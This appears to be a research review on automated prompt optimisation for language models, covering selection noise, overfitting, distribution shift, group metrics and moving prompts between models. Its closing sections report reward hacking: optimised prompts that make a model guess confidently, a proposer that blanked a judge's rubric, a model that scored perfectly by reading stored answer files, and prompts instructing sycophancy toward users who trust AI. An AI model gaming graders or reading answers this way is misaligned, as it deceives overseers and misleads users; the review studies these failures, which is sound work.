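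Prompts can also encode a lot about particular examples without quoting them. In one diagnostic run in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the proposer could read the test examples while it revised the prompt, and accuracy on them reached 95.3%. Without access to those examples, accuracy was 73.4%. Many current optimisers write prompts of several hundred words, long enough to include many rules that fit only a few cases.

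A prompt can get a misleading score without memorising anything. "Let's do the math!" contains no answers, but it could still come first by luck. Picking one prompt out of 20 uses just over four bits of information from the validation messages, which is enough to create an apparent gain of 7 points when there are 100 messages.

### Measuring the winner again

The standard remedy is to score the winning prompt on a test set that the search never used. Its average score there is an unbiased estimate of its performance on new examples, however often the search reused the validation set. This works only once, because if a firm tests five winners and deploys the best, the test set has become another validation set.

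A clean test can still be too small to show which prompt is better. With 100 test messages, the 95% confidence interval around the measured gain extends about 8 points in each direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points, the firm would need about 780 messages. Staff need to judge only the messages on which the two prompts give different answers. At the rate of disagreement seen so far, that would be about 125 messages, or two hours of work at a minute each.

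*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting method called SIREN, which makes fuller use of the fresh examples and accounts for the selection of the prompt.

1. The search finishes, and the developer freezes a shortlist of its prompts.
2. A program splits a fresh set of examples at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. It scores every prompt on the scoring part and gives higher-scoring prompts more weight.
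4. It calculates the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the held-out part.
5. It repeats the process with many random splits and averages the results.

Each split uses separate examples to choose a prompt and to grade it, but across splits any example can serve both purposes. To get a confidence interval without running the search again, the program estimates how much each example affected the final figure, through the grading and through the weights, and then varies those contributions at random. In experiments on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, Zhang and colleagues found that reporting the winning prompt's own score could be too optimistic and could change the conclusion about whether an optimised prompt beat the default one.

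SIREN gives a prompt with score s a weight proportional to e^(s/τ), and its main experiments set τ to 1. With scores between 0 and 1, a prompt at 0.84 then gets only 4% more weight than one at 0.80, so the result is close to a plain average over the shortlist. The firm intends to deploy the top prompt, so it should want an estimate for that prompt alone. Setting τ to 0.01 would give the better prompt 55 times the weight. But the theory behind the intervals relies on the weights changing smoothly, and it doesn't cover picking the top scorer unless that prompt leads by a clear margin. SIREN also treats the shortlist as fixed, so its interval doesn't account for chance variation in which prompts the proposer wrote.

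Another common remedy is to stop the search early, which Yang and colleagues suggest along with using more training examples. Stopping early does little to reduce the effect of luck in selection, because that effect grows very slowly with the number of candidates. It may help more with prompts that accumulate special rules during the search, like the STEVE prompt that got worse as it grew. The firm could stop when validation accuracy has not improved for several rounds, or prefer the shorter of two prompts whose scores are within a standard error of each other.

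### Choosing more informative examples

Only 16 of the firm's 100 messages told its two prompts apart. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, try to find such examples and search with those alone. For one question, let pⱼ be the probability that the model answers correctly under prompt j, and suppose the model answers M times under each prompt. The variance of the measured scores across prompts is then roughly

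average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/M + variance of pⱼ

The first term is noise from the model's varying answers, and the second is the real difference between the prompts. A search can make progress only if that difference is large enough to detect despite the noise.

Gao and colleagues measured both the real differences between prompts and the noise, using 16 prompts and 128 answers per question. The real differences were larger than the noise on IFBench's training examples but smaller than it on AIME problems. Adding more AIME problems made the real differences smaller still, because a prompt that helped on one problem often hurt on another and the effects cancelled out. Their method, p1, keeps only the few questions whose combined score varies most between prompts after subtracting the noise.

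Searching with a few well-chosen problems sometimes worked well on AIME. The task model, Qwen3-4B, scored 47.0% on the 2025 problems without a search and 47.2% after a search that used all 30 problems from 2024. A search that used only two well-chosen problems from 2024 produced a prompt that scored 54.0% and also helped on three other sets of competition problems. A second pair led to 50.1%. Two searches that each used a single problem led to 47.8% and 45.0%, so one problem was too few.

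On IFBench, using fewer examples led to steadily worse overfitting.

| Training examples | Gain on those examples (points) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 35.0 |
| 64 (all) | 15 | 39.5 |
| 16 | 18 | 37.4 |
| 4 | 25 | 35.7 |
| 1 | 38 | 35.4 |

The AIME result is consistent with the selection-noise formula. More examples always give a more accurate estimate of a prompt's average gain, but if the prompts barely differ on average, even a precise estimate gives the search little basis for choosing between them. A small set of examples on which the prompts' scores differ widely lets the search move further from its starting prompt, but only a separate test can show whether the new prompt is better.

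Customers of closed models may find p1 hard to use as it stands. The search behind these results trains the proposer's weights by reinforcement learning, so the proposer must be an open model. GEPA scored 46.7% when it used the best pair of AIME problems for training and 46.4% when it used them for validation, both slightly below the model's score without any search. Finding the informative questions also takes a lot of computation, because 16 prompts with 128 answers to each of 30 questions come to 61,440 rollouts. The firm could apply the idea with less computation by noting which messages get different answers from its first 20 candidate prompts and giving the proposer more of those. It should still choose and test the final prompt on an ordinary sample, because a set of messages chosen this way doesn't show how often the prompt will be right on the firm's real mail.

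## Other inputs, other groups, other models

A clean test set corrects for luck in the choice of a prompt, but it comes from the same source as the validation set and gives only one average for one model. The firm's prompt could score 84% on a thousand fresh summer messages and do badly in autumn, when customers start writing about gas heaters. It could also serve some customers worse than the seed did, or stop working well when the provider replaces the model.

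### When the inputs change

Write L(p) for prompt p's average error on the training examples and L′(p) for its average error on examples from a different source. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, define the generalisation gap as

Δ(p) = L′(p) − L(p)

Fu and colleagues define "prompt distributional overfitting" as a search lowering the training error but widening the gap between that error and the error on inputs from a different distribution. This definition is a little too broad. Suppose a search on the firm's summer messages cuts the summer error from 20% to 16% and the autumn error from 30% to 28%. The gap grows from 10 points to 12, yet the new prompt is better in both seasons. To choose between the two prompts, the firm should compare their autumn errors directly.

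Researchers have worked on the problem since at least 2023, when Moxin Li and colleagues published a method called GPO. It uses the task model to label examples from the new source, keeps the labels on which several prompts agree, and includes those labelled examples in the search.

Fu and colleagues focus on one cause, which is that prompts collect narrow rules. In a task about counting objects, "List each item before counting" helps with almost every question, while "Count tomatoes as vegetables" helps only when there are tomatoes. They describe the problem with a measure of inefficiency:

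I(p) = number of tokens × (1 − average scope of the rules)

A rule's scope is the share of inputs to which it applies. A 200-token prompt whose rules apply to 40% of inputs on average has an inefficiency of 120, and a 100-token prompt with an average scope of 80% has an inefficiency of 20. Ideally, the search would minimise L(p) + λI(p), where I(p) is the prompt's inefficiency and λ sets how much it matters. But nobody can calculate a rule's scope over inputs that haven't arrived yet, so TextReg replaces the formula with written advice at each step.

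1. **Filter the feedback.** A model sorts each proposed correction into general rules, patches for a single case, and changes of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also consults a list of how often similar rules have come up before, because a correction that keeps recurring is more likely to be general.
2. **Inspect the last edit.** If the prompt grew by more than 20%, the model writes advice to shorten it. If the model judges that the rules became narrower, it writes advice to generalise them.
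3. **Rewrite.** The proposer makes the correction from step 1 and follows the advice from step 2 where the two are compatible.

For the firm, TextReg might discard "Treat messages about order 4471 as urgent" and keep "Treat possible danger to people as urgent". The second rule would also cover a gas leak that no training message mentions.

Fu and colleagues searched for prompts using puzzles with three objects, then tested those prompts on puzzles with five and seven. In the logical deduction puzzles, the model has to work out the order of the objects, and in the tracking puzzles, it has to work out where each object ends up after a series of swaps. The table shows the average accuracy of four small open models.

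| Test puzzles | Plain step-by-step prompt (%) | TextGrad (%) | TextGrad with extra calls (%) | TextReg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 64.1 |

On average, TextGrad did no better on the larger puzzles than a plain request to think step by step. TextReg led TextGrad by 7.0 points but made about twice as many proposer calls. When TextGrad used a similar number of calls to choose among eight rewrites at each step, TextReg's average lead fell to 2.3 points. Most of the original lead therefore came from the extra calls, or at least TextGrad could close most of the gap by making more calls.

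TextGrad's prompts would have scored higher on an ordinary test set. On new three-object puzzles, they scored 92.2% and 89.8%, against 91.5% and 86.0% for TextReg's. However, the comparison with the larger puzzles changes the model as well as the inputs, because the search used Qwen2.5-7B and the main tests used other models. On seven-object tracking with Llama-3-8B, TextReg led by 10.3 points when the search had used Qwen, but by only 3.2 points when both the search and the test used Llama.

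Prompt length doesn't fully explain the difference in accuracy between the methods. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351 over 12 steps, while their accuracy on seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts ended at 160 tokens and 47.0% accuracy. Another optimiser, REVOLVE, produced shorter prompts of 131 tokens, but they reached only 43.9%.

Prompts can also keep working on different inputs without any special protection. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) used a version of GEPA to help Qwen3.5-9B separate the conversations in a busy chat room. The search used technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system. On chats from another platform, Slack, the best result was 66.9 on an average of seven measures, up from 47.3 with the seed prompt. But the lead over the best hand-refined prompt was only 1.2 points, compared with 11.2 on the Ubuntu chats.

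The firm can estimate its own risk by splitting its messages by date or product instead of at random. For example, it could search for a prompt using messages from May to July and test it on messages from August. This would show whether rules from one period help in the next, but not how the prompt handles a product that doesn't exist yet.

### Averages that hide broken answers

An average doesn't show which answers changed, even when the inputs stay the same. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* counts the examples that a new prompt fixes, R, and those it breaks, G. The net change is R − G, and churn, the total number of changed outcomes, is R + G. The firm's candidate fixed 10 messages and broke 6, so its net change is 4 and its churn is 16.

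| Test | Task model | Fixed | Broken | Net change | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 9 | −1 | 49 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 23 | +8 | 393 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 | 2 | +10 | 42 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 10 | 0 | +10 | 38 |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions. On the hearsay task, accuracy barely moved, yet a third of the outcomes changed. Churn was at least five times the net change in five of the nine combinations of task and model. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because repeating a test with the same prompt also altered some outcomes. The firm should therefore run the seed prompt twice and count how many answers differ before attributing changes to the new prompt.

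Telling the proposer which examples broke seems to make its edits less disruptive. In an experiment on hearsay with five runs per version, this information cut average churn from 5.2 to 3.1 of the 25 training examples per round. Test accuracy still fell by more than 5 points with or without this information.

Broken answers matter most when they affect the same group of people. Suppose 20 of the firm's 100 messages come from business customers, and the new prompt fixes one of these and breaks five. Accuracy falls by 20 points for business customers and rises by 10 for everyone else, so the overall gain is still 4 points. But with only six changed answers, a result this bad for business customers would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Splitting the results by group can reveal real harm, but it leaves less evidence about each group.

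### What a gain for the worst group measures

Some researchers try to protect groups by judging a prompt on whichever group it serves worst. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested what a gain on this measure means. They used three benchmarks of yes-or-no questions with Gemma 3 12B as the task model:

- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and its groups are eight identities that a comment may mention, such as a religion or a race.
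- MultiNLI asks whether one statement contradicts another, and its groups are ten genres of text.
- Multilingual toxicity asks the CivilComments question in six languages.

For each benchmark, they collected prompts from several optimisers, including APE, EvoPrompt and GEPA (and GPO on CivilComments). They added 11 versions of the seed that changed only how strict the model should be in unclear cases. They scored each group by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "yes" examples and on "no" examples. A prompt's worst-group score is the lowest of these, and its gain is

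min over groups of BA(prompt) − min over groups of BA(seed)

This figure depends on two selections from noisy measurements, since the researcher picks the best prompt and the formula uses the worst group. To find how large a gain chance alone would produce, Marchenko and Somov shifted every prompt's average gain to zero, much as Giummarra and colleagues did, and recorded the largest gain in each of 4,000 random resamples of the test examples.

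| Benchmark | Prompts | Best gain (points) | Average best gain by chance | 95th percentile by chance | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.014 |
| Multilingual toxicity | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 useless prompts would gain on average. This can happen because chance gains vary from sample to sample, and about three quarters of the resamples reached 1.9 points or more.

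Chance gains are large for the worst group partly because each group contains only a fraction of the test examples. On all three benchmarks, they were about three times as large as for the whole test set. On CivilComments, the worst group also varied between resamples. For a typical prompt, the group that came last in the full test came last in only 47% of resamples. Different prompts then have different worst groups, so their errors are less alike and the luckiest prompt scores further above the rest.

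The prompts did change the model's behaviour on CivilComments. Marchenko and Somov also measured each prompt's accuracy on whichever class, "toxic" or "not toxic", the model classified less accurately. On this measure, 31 of the 36 prompts differed significantly from the seed. But none significantly raised balanced accuracy over the whole test, and five lowered it. The prompts mostly changed how readily the model called a comment toxic, which reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

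The worst-group measure can also miss a real improvement. With the seed prompt, Amharic was the worst language in the toxicity test, at 72.1%. One of GEPA's prompts raised it to 78.2%, a significant gain of 6.1 points. But German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the new worst language, so the worst-group score rose only 2.4 points, from 72.1% to 74.5%, which was not significant. GEPA's prompt caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments, while the best of the 11 simple edits caught 76% at nearly the same rate of false alarms, so a change in strictness alone does not explain the Amharic gain.

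A single minimum shows neither the 6.1-point change for Amharic speakers nor the possible loss for German speakers. People concerned with either group would want to know these figures, so a developer should report the change for each group alongside the minimum.

The number of groups matters too. Marchenko and Somov found that 17 of the 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the seed on MultiNLI as a whole. When they divided the same examples, with the same answers, at random into ten groups and compared the lowest group score, typically none of the prompts was significantly better. If the firm wants to protect business customers, it should choose that group in advance and label more of their messages, rather than divide 100 messages among ten kinds of customer.

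### Moving a prompt to another model

Four optimised prompts in these experiments significantly helped the group that started out worst. Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on two other models. With the seed prompt, these models were about as accurate as Gemma and mostly did poorly on the same groups.

| Prompt | Group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, run 1 | Amharic | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
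| GEPA, run 2 | Amharic | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE | Magazine pieces about language | +3.2 | −3.4 (significant) | −3.4 (significant) |
| GEPA | Magazine pieces about language | +3.8 | −2.4 (significant) | 0.0 |

None of the gains carried over from Gemma. Three of the eight new results were significant losses, whereas they should have been close to zero if the original gains were luck. All eight also differed significantly from the Gemma result. The prompts therefore seem to have fitted Gemma's particular errors. The evidence is limited to four prompts and two kinds of task, but the check cost less than $2.50 per benchmark.

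Agrawal and colleagues found the opposite when they took the prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and ran them on GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Benchmark | Gain with Qwen's prompts (points) | Gain with GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 27.7 | 31.0 |
| PUPA | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| HoVer | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| AIME-2025 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| IFBench | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| LiveBench-Math | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Average | 9.0 | 12.2 |

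The borrowed prompts beat the ones that MIPROv2 and TextGrad wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. HotpotQA, PUPA and HoVer account for 88% of the borrowed prompts' total gain. On the other three benchmarks, they gained an average of 2.2 points, compared with 7.0 for the model's own prompts.

In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (March 2026) report results that fall between these two. They used a simplified GEPA to write prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, then tried those prompts on three other models. The tasks were graduate-level science questions and algebra proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

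| Model | Algebra, before and after the search (%) | Science, before and after the search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.7 to 100.0 | 88.9 to 94.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 to 61.1 | 88.9 to 91.7 |
| GLM 5 | 91.7 to 94.4 | 88.9 to 91.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0 to 50.0 | 80.6 to 80.6 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that the gains often depend on behaviour specific to one model, but I think their figures support a weaker conclusion. They note that a hand-written prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning scored higher than the optimised one for Claude on both tasks and for GLM 5 on algebra. Every score is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that each test had 36 problems and that the difference was a single problem in all three cases. The optimised prompts never scored lower than the prompts the search started from, and the largest gain on another model, 11 points for GPT-5.4-mini,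 was bigger than DeepSeek's own.

Other experiments in moving prompts between models also had mixed results. Lesort and colleagues tried each model's best chess prompt on the other models, and accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings and fell in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimised system prompts between models, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% on a test of whether one text supports or contradicts another. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the solved examples in prompts as far as possible for one model. The shortened prompts usually worked on five other models, but one written for a Qwen model failed on all five.

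### Task facts and model quirks

A plausible explanation for these results is that facts about the task carry over to other models, while corrections for one model's errors do not. "Treat a smell of gas as urgent" describes what the firm wants, so it should help any model that didn't already follow the rule. "Mark fewer messages as urgent" corrects a model that raises too many false alarms. If the next model raises too few, the same instruction will make it miss more emergencies.

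GEPA's results fit this explanation. The seed prompts for HotpotQA and PUPA left out task information that any model needs. The toxicity prompts had less to add because a capable model already knows roughly what a toxic comment is. Much of their effect was to change how strict the model was. Marchenko and Somov measured this for 25 CivilComments prompts on Gemma and GPT-4o-mini. They measured each prompt's effect on the model's weaker answer very reliably, but the effects on the two models had a correlation of only 0.28.

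The chess study offers further support. The prompt written for Jev 1.13 can't have helped that model by fixing the format of its answers, and it improved all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% average of the best optimiser for that model. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which consisted mostly of examples, brought by far the largest gain on its own model but lowered the accuracy of five of the other seven.

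Takada and colleagues come closest to testing the explanation, because they optimised the task instructions and the layout of the chat messages separately. For Qwen3.5-9B, new layouts helped in all four set-ups, while new instructions helped less consistently. For Gemma-4-12B, the instructions improved on the seed in every set-up where the search had changed them, but the layouts did worse than the seed in most. The benefit of a layout may therefore be largely specific to one model, although the layouts also contained brief instructions, so the experiment didn't fully separate the two.

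Nobody can sort every sentence of a prompt this way with confidence. An instruction to check the working may help any model, or may only correct errors that one model tends to make. The explanation also doesn't predict how much a prompt will help another model, since a stronger model may already work that way without the prompt.

### When the provider changes the model

Customers of closed models eventually have to deal with transfer, because providers retire models and may change a hosted model without renaming it. According to *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Ma, Yang and Kästner found in 2024 that 10.9% of predictions in a toxicity task got worse across API updates. In 87.9% of the cases where an update raised overall accuracy, it also broke some predictions that had been correct.

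Newer models can also interpret the same instructions differently. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how a company moved its search product to newer GPT models. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, which the paper quotes, the model follows explicit instructions more closely than earlier models and infers unstated rules less. A prompt that left rules for the old model to infer may therefore need to state them. The company rewrote its prompts to follow the guide and built a set of tests for future moves.

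Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe a larger migration in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*. Their company, Verint, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They say such replacements come up about once a year.

1. They listed the models that met the company's legal, privacy and cost requirements.
2. They ran the existing prompt and removed models that could not reliably produce the required output format. Qwen3-32B failed at first, but adding examples of the format to the prompt fixed it.
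3. They compared the remaining models with the old one on correct answers and refusals. A judge model did most of the marking, and the researchers marked a sample themselves to estimate how often the judge was wrong.
4. They removed models that were slower, refused more often or did not clearly improve on the old model's accuracy, then checked the style of the answers.
5. They chose models that together covered every region and type of input.

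They settled on Qwen3-32B and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. They then tried to improve the old prompt for Nova 2 Lite, and compared each new version with the original.

| New prompt | Company questions, change in points (90% interval) | HotpotQA, change in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's prompt-optimisation tool | +2.5 (−1.6 to 7.0) | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) |
| MIPROv2, searching by F1 | +8.0 (3.0 to 13.7) | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.1) |
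| MIPROv2, searching by a judge's marks | +6.6 (1.7 to 12.2) | −2.2 (−5.9 to 1.4) |
| By hand, key instructions in capitals | +2.6 (−2.0 to 7.6) | +1.7 (−1.1 to 4.6) |

MIPROv2's prompts did better on the company's own questions, but there were only 51 of them, and the model refused to answer more often. Casey and colleagues concluded that no new prompt was clearly better and that the old one had carried over surprisingly well. The old prompt mostly told the model to answer only from the supplied sources and in a fixed format, both of which the task requires.

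Starting a new search from the old prompt can also fail to improve results. In *Rethinking Prompt Optimization*, Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025) moved optimised prompts from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o on five tasks. Used unchanged, these prompts generally beat the short default prompts, by 1.3% to 3.3%. But an ordinary search starting from them often did no better than one starting from the defaults, and sometimes did worse. Davari and colleagues attribute this to the early rounds, in which the proposer sees only errors and may overwrite instructions that were working.

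Their method, BReAD, therefore also has a model identify the parts of the prompt that led to correct answers, so that the proposer keeps them. It collects several pieces of feedback on the same examples and summarises the points on which they agree. Davari and colleagues report that this improved accuracy after the move and needed fewer rounds than the ordinary search. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025), a later version of the work, states the aim as

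minimise R_new(p), with p close to p_old

where R_new is the error on the new model and p_old is the old prompt. The constraint protects useful task facts, but it also protects corrections for the old model's quirks. If the firm's old prompt contains "Mark fewer messages as urgent", a search that stays close to it may keep an instruction that the new model doesn't need.

The firm should therefore keep its labelled messages, its original seed and a note of why it added each rule. While both models are still available, it can try three prompts on the new one: the seed, the current prompt, and a version that keeps the rules about gas leaks and hospitals but drops the corrections for the old model. It can start the new search from whichever does best, and the search will usually cost only a few dollars because the labels already exist. Before switching, it should test the result on fresh messages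 and read the ones that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong. Running the same labelled messages every month would also help it notice if the provider changes the model without announcing it.

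## When the score is not what was wanted

Better labels, larger samples and tests on new inputs all give a more accurate estimate of the score. But if the score doesn't quite measure what the firm wants, a search can raise the score and still make the system worse.

Suppose the model also drafts a reply to each customer, and a judge model grades each draft from 0 to 10. The judge can't look up orders, so it can't tell a real delivery date from an invented one, and it gives higher grades to replies that sound confident. The firm gains 1 unit from a correct reply, loses 2 from a false one, and gains nothing when the model passes the question to a colleague. The model has the facts for 70 of 100 questions. The seed prompt tells it to pass the other 30 to a colleague. A candidate prompt tells it to give every customer a clear, definite answer, so it guesses on those 30 and gets 6 right.

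| Reply | Judge's grade | Value to the firm | Replies with the seed | Replies with the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain tone | 8 | 1 | 70 | 0 |
| Correct, confident tone | 9 | 1 | 0 | 76 |
| Passed to a colleague | 4 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| False, confident tone | 7 | −2 | 0 | 24 |

The average grade rises from 6.8 to 8.5, while the value to the firm falls from 70 units to 28. The grade is a proxy for what the firm wants. When a system raises a proxy score by exploiting flaws in it, researchers call this reward hacking.

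More data would not help, because grading more drafts shrinks the gap between the measured score Ŝ(p) and the expected score S(p), but not the gap between S(p) and the prompt's real value Q(p). With 10,000 drafts the judge would still score the candidate higher, and a fresh test set graded by the same judge would confirm the gain. The instruction to be definite generalises to new customers and topics, so it raises the score there too while making the drafts worse. A prompt fitted only to some validation messages would do less harm, because its effect would mostly disappear on new ones.

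A judge's errors matter only when they favour one prompt over another. If the judge gave every draft one point too many, the ranking of prompts would be the same. Staff could find the error in this case by checking 50 of the candidate's drafts against the order records, because about 12 of the drafts would be false.

### Reports from working searches

Similar failures have happened in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automated prompt searches for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In one search, a judge compared the model's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to key terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a standard passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

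The fault can also lie in the scoring program. Another search was meant to bring a judge's 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to human ratings. The proposer replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings in the expected format, and the program filled in a 3 each time. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the original judge's mix of 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program chose the placeholder prompt.

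In a third case, a bug in the program that imported labels marked some faulty contracts as acceptable. The model correctly reported that tax clauses were missing and lost points for it, so the optimiser deleted the rules about tax from the prompt. Someone could also mislead a search deliberately by tampering with the labels or the feedback. The firm should therefore limit who can change them and keep a separate copy for the final test.

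These cases come from one engineer's account, with 9 to 100 examples per task and mostly single runs, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. Singhal and colleagues tried to measure how often a milder kind occurs. They optimised 148 requests with requirements that a program can check, then had a judge model flag prompts that gamed the check. It flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from their own method. One TextGrad prompt changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", which makes the check easier to pass but adds a restriction the user never asked for. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, and no person checked its decisions, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than either rate. When Singhal and colleagues told the proposer to make only minimal changes, the flagged share fell to 31%, but the share of prompts that passed every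 check in 20 runs also fell, from 82.4% to 75.7%.

Repairing the judge may not be easy. Wahi's judge of code quality initially matched the reference rating for 46.3% of 54 code directories. Four rounds of changes to its instructions brought no improvement. Asking it to give reasons before the rating raised agreement to 51.9%. This is weak evidence for any particular repair, because the gain was only three directories and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings.

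Wahi relies more on checks that a model cannot overrule. For example, a program rejects any edit that breaks the output format, even if a reviewing model approves it. Wahi also plants a few test cases whose official answer is absurd, such as one that treats an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. A model would not reach these answers by analysing the text properly, so a perfect score is a warning that it may have copied them. One such case, included by accident, revealed that a model had scored 47 out of 47 by reading answers stored in files. Without access to those files, it scored 68.1%.

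### Weights, selection and prompts

Prompt search is only one way to exploit a faulty score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares it with training the model's weights and with best-of-n selection, which generates n outputs from an unchanged model and returns the highest-scoring one. If the score favours long answers, training can make the model wordier, selection can pick the longest draft, and prompt search can add "explain in detail" to the prompt.

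Wahi works through an example with a model that has only five possible outputs.

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, and proxy B overrates the most common one, a. Simple formulas represent training and prompting. The prompting formula can only shift probability along a single scale, from a towards e or back, up to a fixed limit. The averages below are for each method at its strongest setting.

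| Method | Proxy A | True value under A | Proxy B | True value under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Training | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Best of 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

Under proxy A, moderate optimisation helps. Picking the best of 8 outputs raises the true value to 0.68, because the good output c still wins often. With 100 outputs, d and e usually win instead, and the true value falls to 0.29, below where it started. Prompting ends with the highest true value because its limit keeps it from concentrating on e. Under proxy B, the same limit gives almost no protection, because the model already produces the overrated output half the time and a small push towards it is enough to do harm.

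This is arithmetic, not an experiment on language models, and a real prompt can change a model's behaviour in many more ways than along one scale. But it explains why a small edit can be dangerous. Language models readily guess with confidence, so one sentence in a prompt can make them do it.

A limit on how far the model's behaviour moves does give some guarantee. Let g be the amount by which the proxy overrates the model on average, and g₀ the same figure for the starting model. Then

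|g − g₀| ≤ M · √(d/2)

where M is the range of the judge's errors and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved. If the errors span one point and d is 0.02, the overrating can grow by at most 0.1 points. Developers can penalise d during training. A customer who can't see the model's probabilities can't calculate it, and a cap on the number of edits is no substitute, since a one-line edit can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

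Wahi also points out that a bad instruction in a shared prompt affects every later answer, whereas a bad choice among drafts may affect only one. But Wahi adds that people can read a prompt, compare it with the previous version and restore the old one.

### How often the prompt states the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested how useful that readability is. They built three environments, each with a deliberate fault in its score. The optimiser maximised this score, the proxy reward, and they separately measured a true reward closer to what they wanted. Both rewards run from 0 to 1.

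- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice exam questions, half of which contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer. There are six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or a piece of code that appears to check the answer. The proxy rewards the hinted answer where there is a hint and the correct answer elsewhere. The true reward always requires the correct answer.
- **Targeted Sycophancy** has simulated users who ask about a delusional idea. Notes from past conversations reveal that half of them trust AI uncritically and the rest are sceptical. For trusting users, the proxy rewards agreement. For sceptical ones, it rewards things like empathy, facts and a more realistic explanation. The true reward applies this second standard to everyone.
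- **Word Chain** asks for a short chain of words in which each neighbouring pair appears in a common phrase, followed by reasons why each link might be invalid. The judge for the proxy receives the whole reply, so honest self-criticism can cost points. The true reward averages two scores, one for the chain with the commentary removed and one for including real self-criticism.

GEPA wrote prompts for the task model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Opus as the proposer. The highest-scoring prompts all relied on the exploit. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same Qwen model on each proxy by reinforcement learning.

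| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Exploited when possible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, answer-checking code | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92 |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92 |

The prompts also stated this openly. The first told the model to follow the code "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy", and the second sorted users into believers and sceptics and gave a strategy for each. In Word Chain, the prompt told the model to call every link valid. The persuasion worked, judging by the true reward, which implies that the same chains scored only about 0.40 when the judge could not see the commentary.

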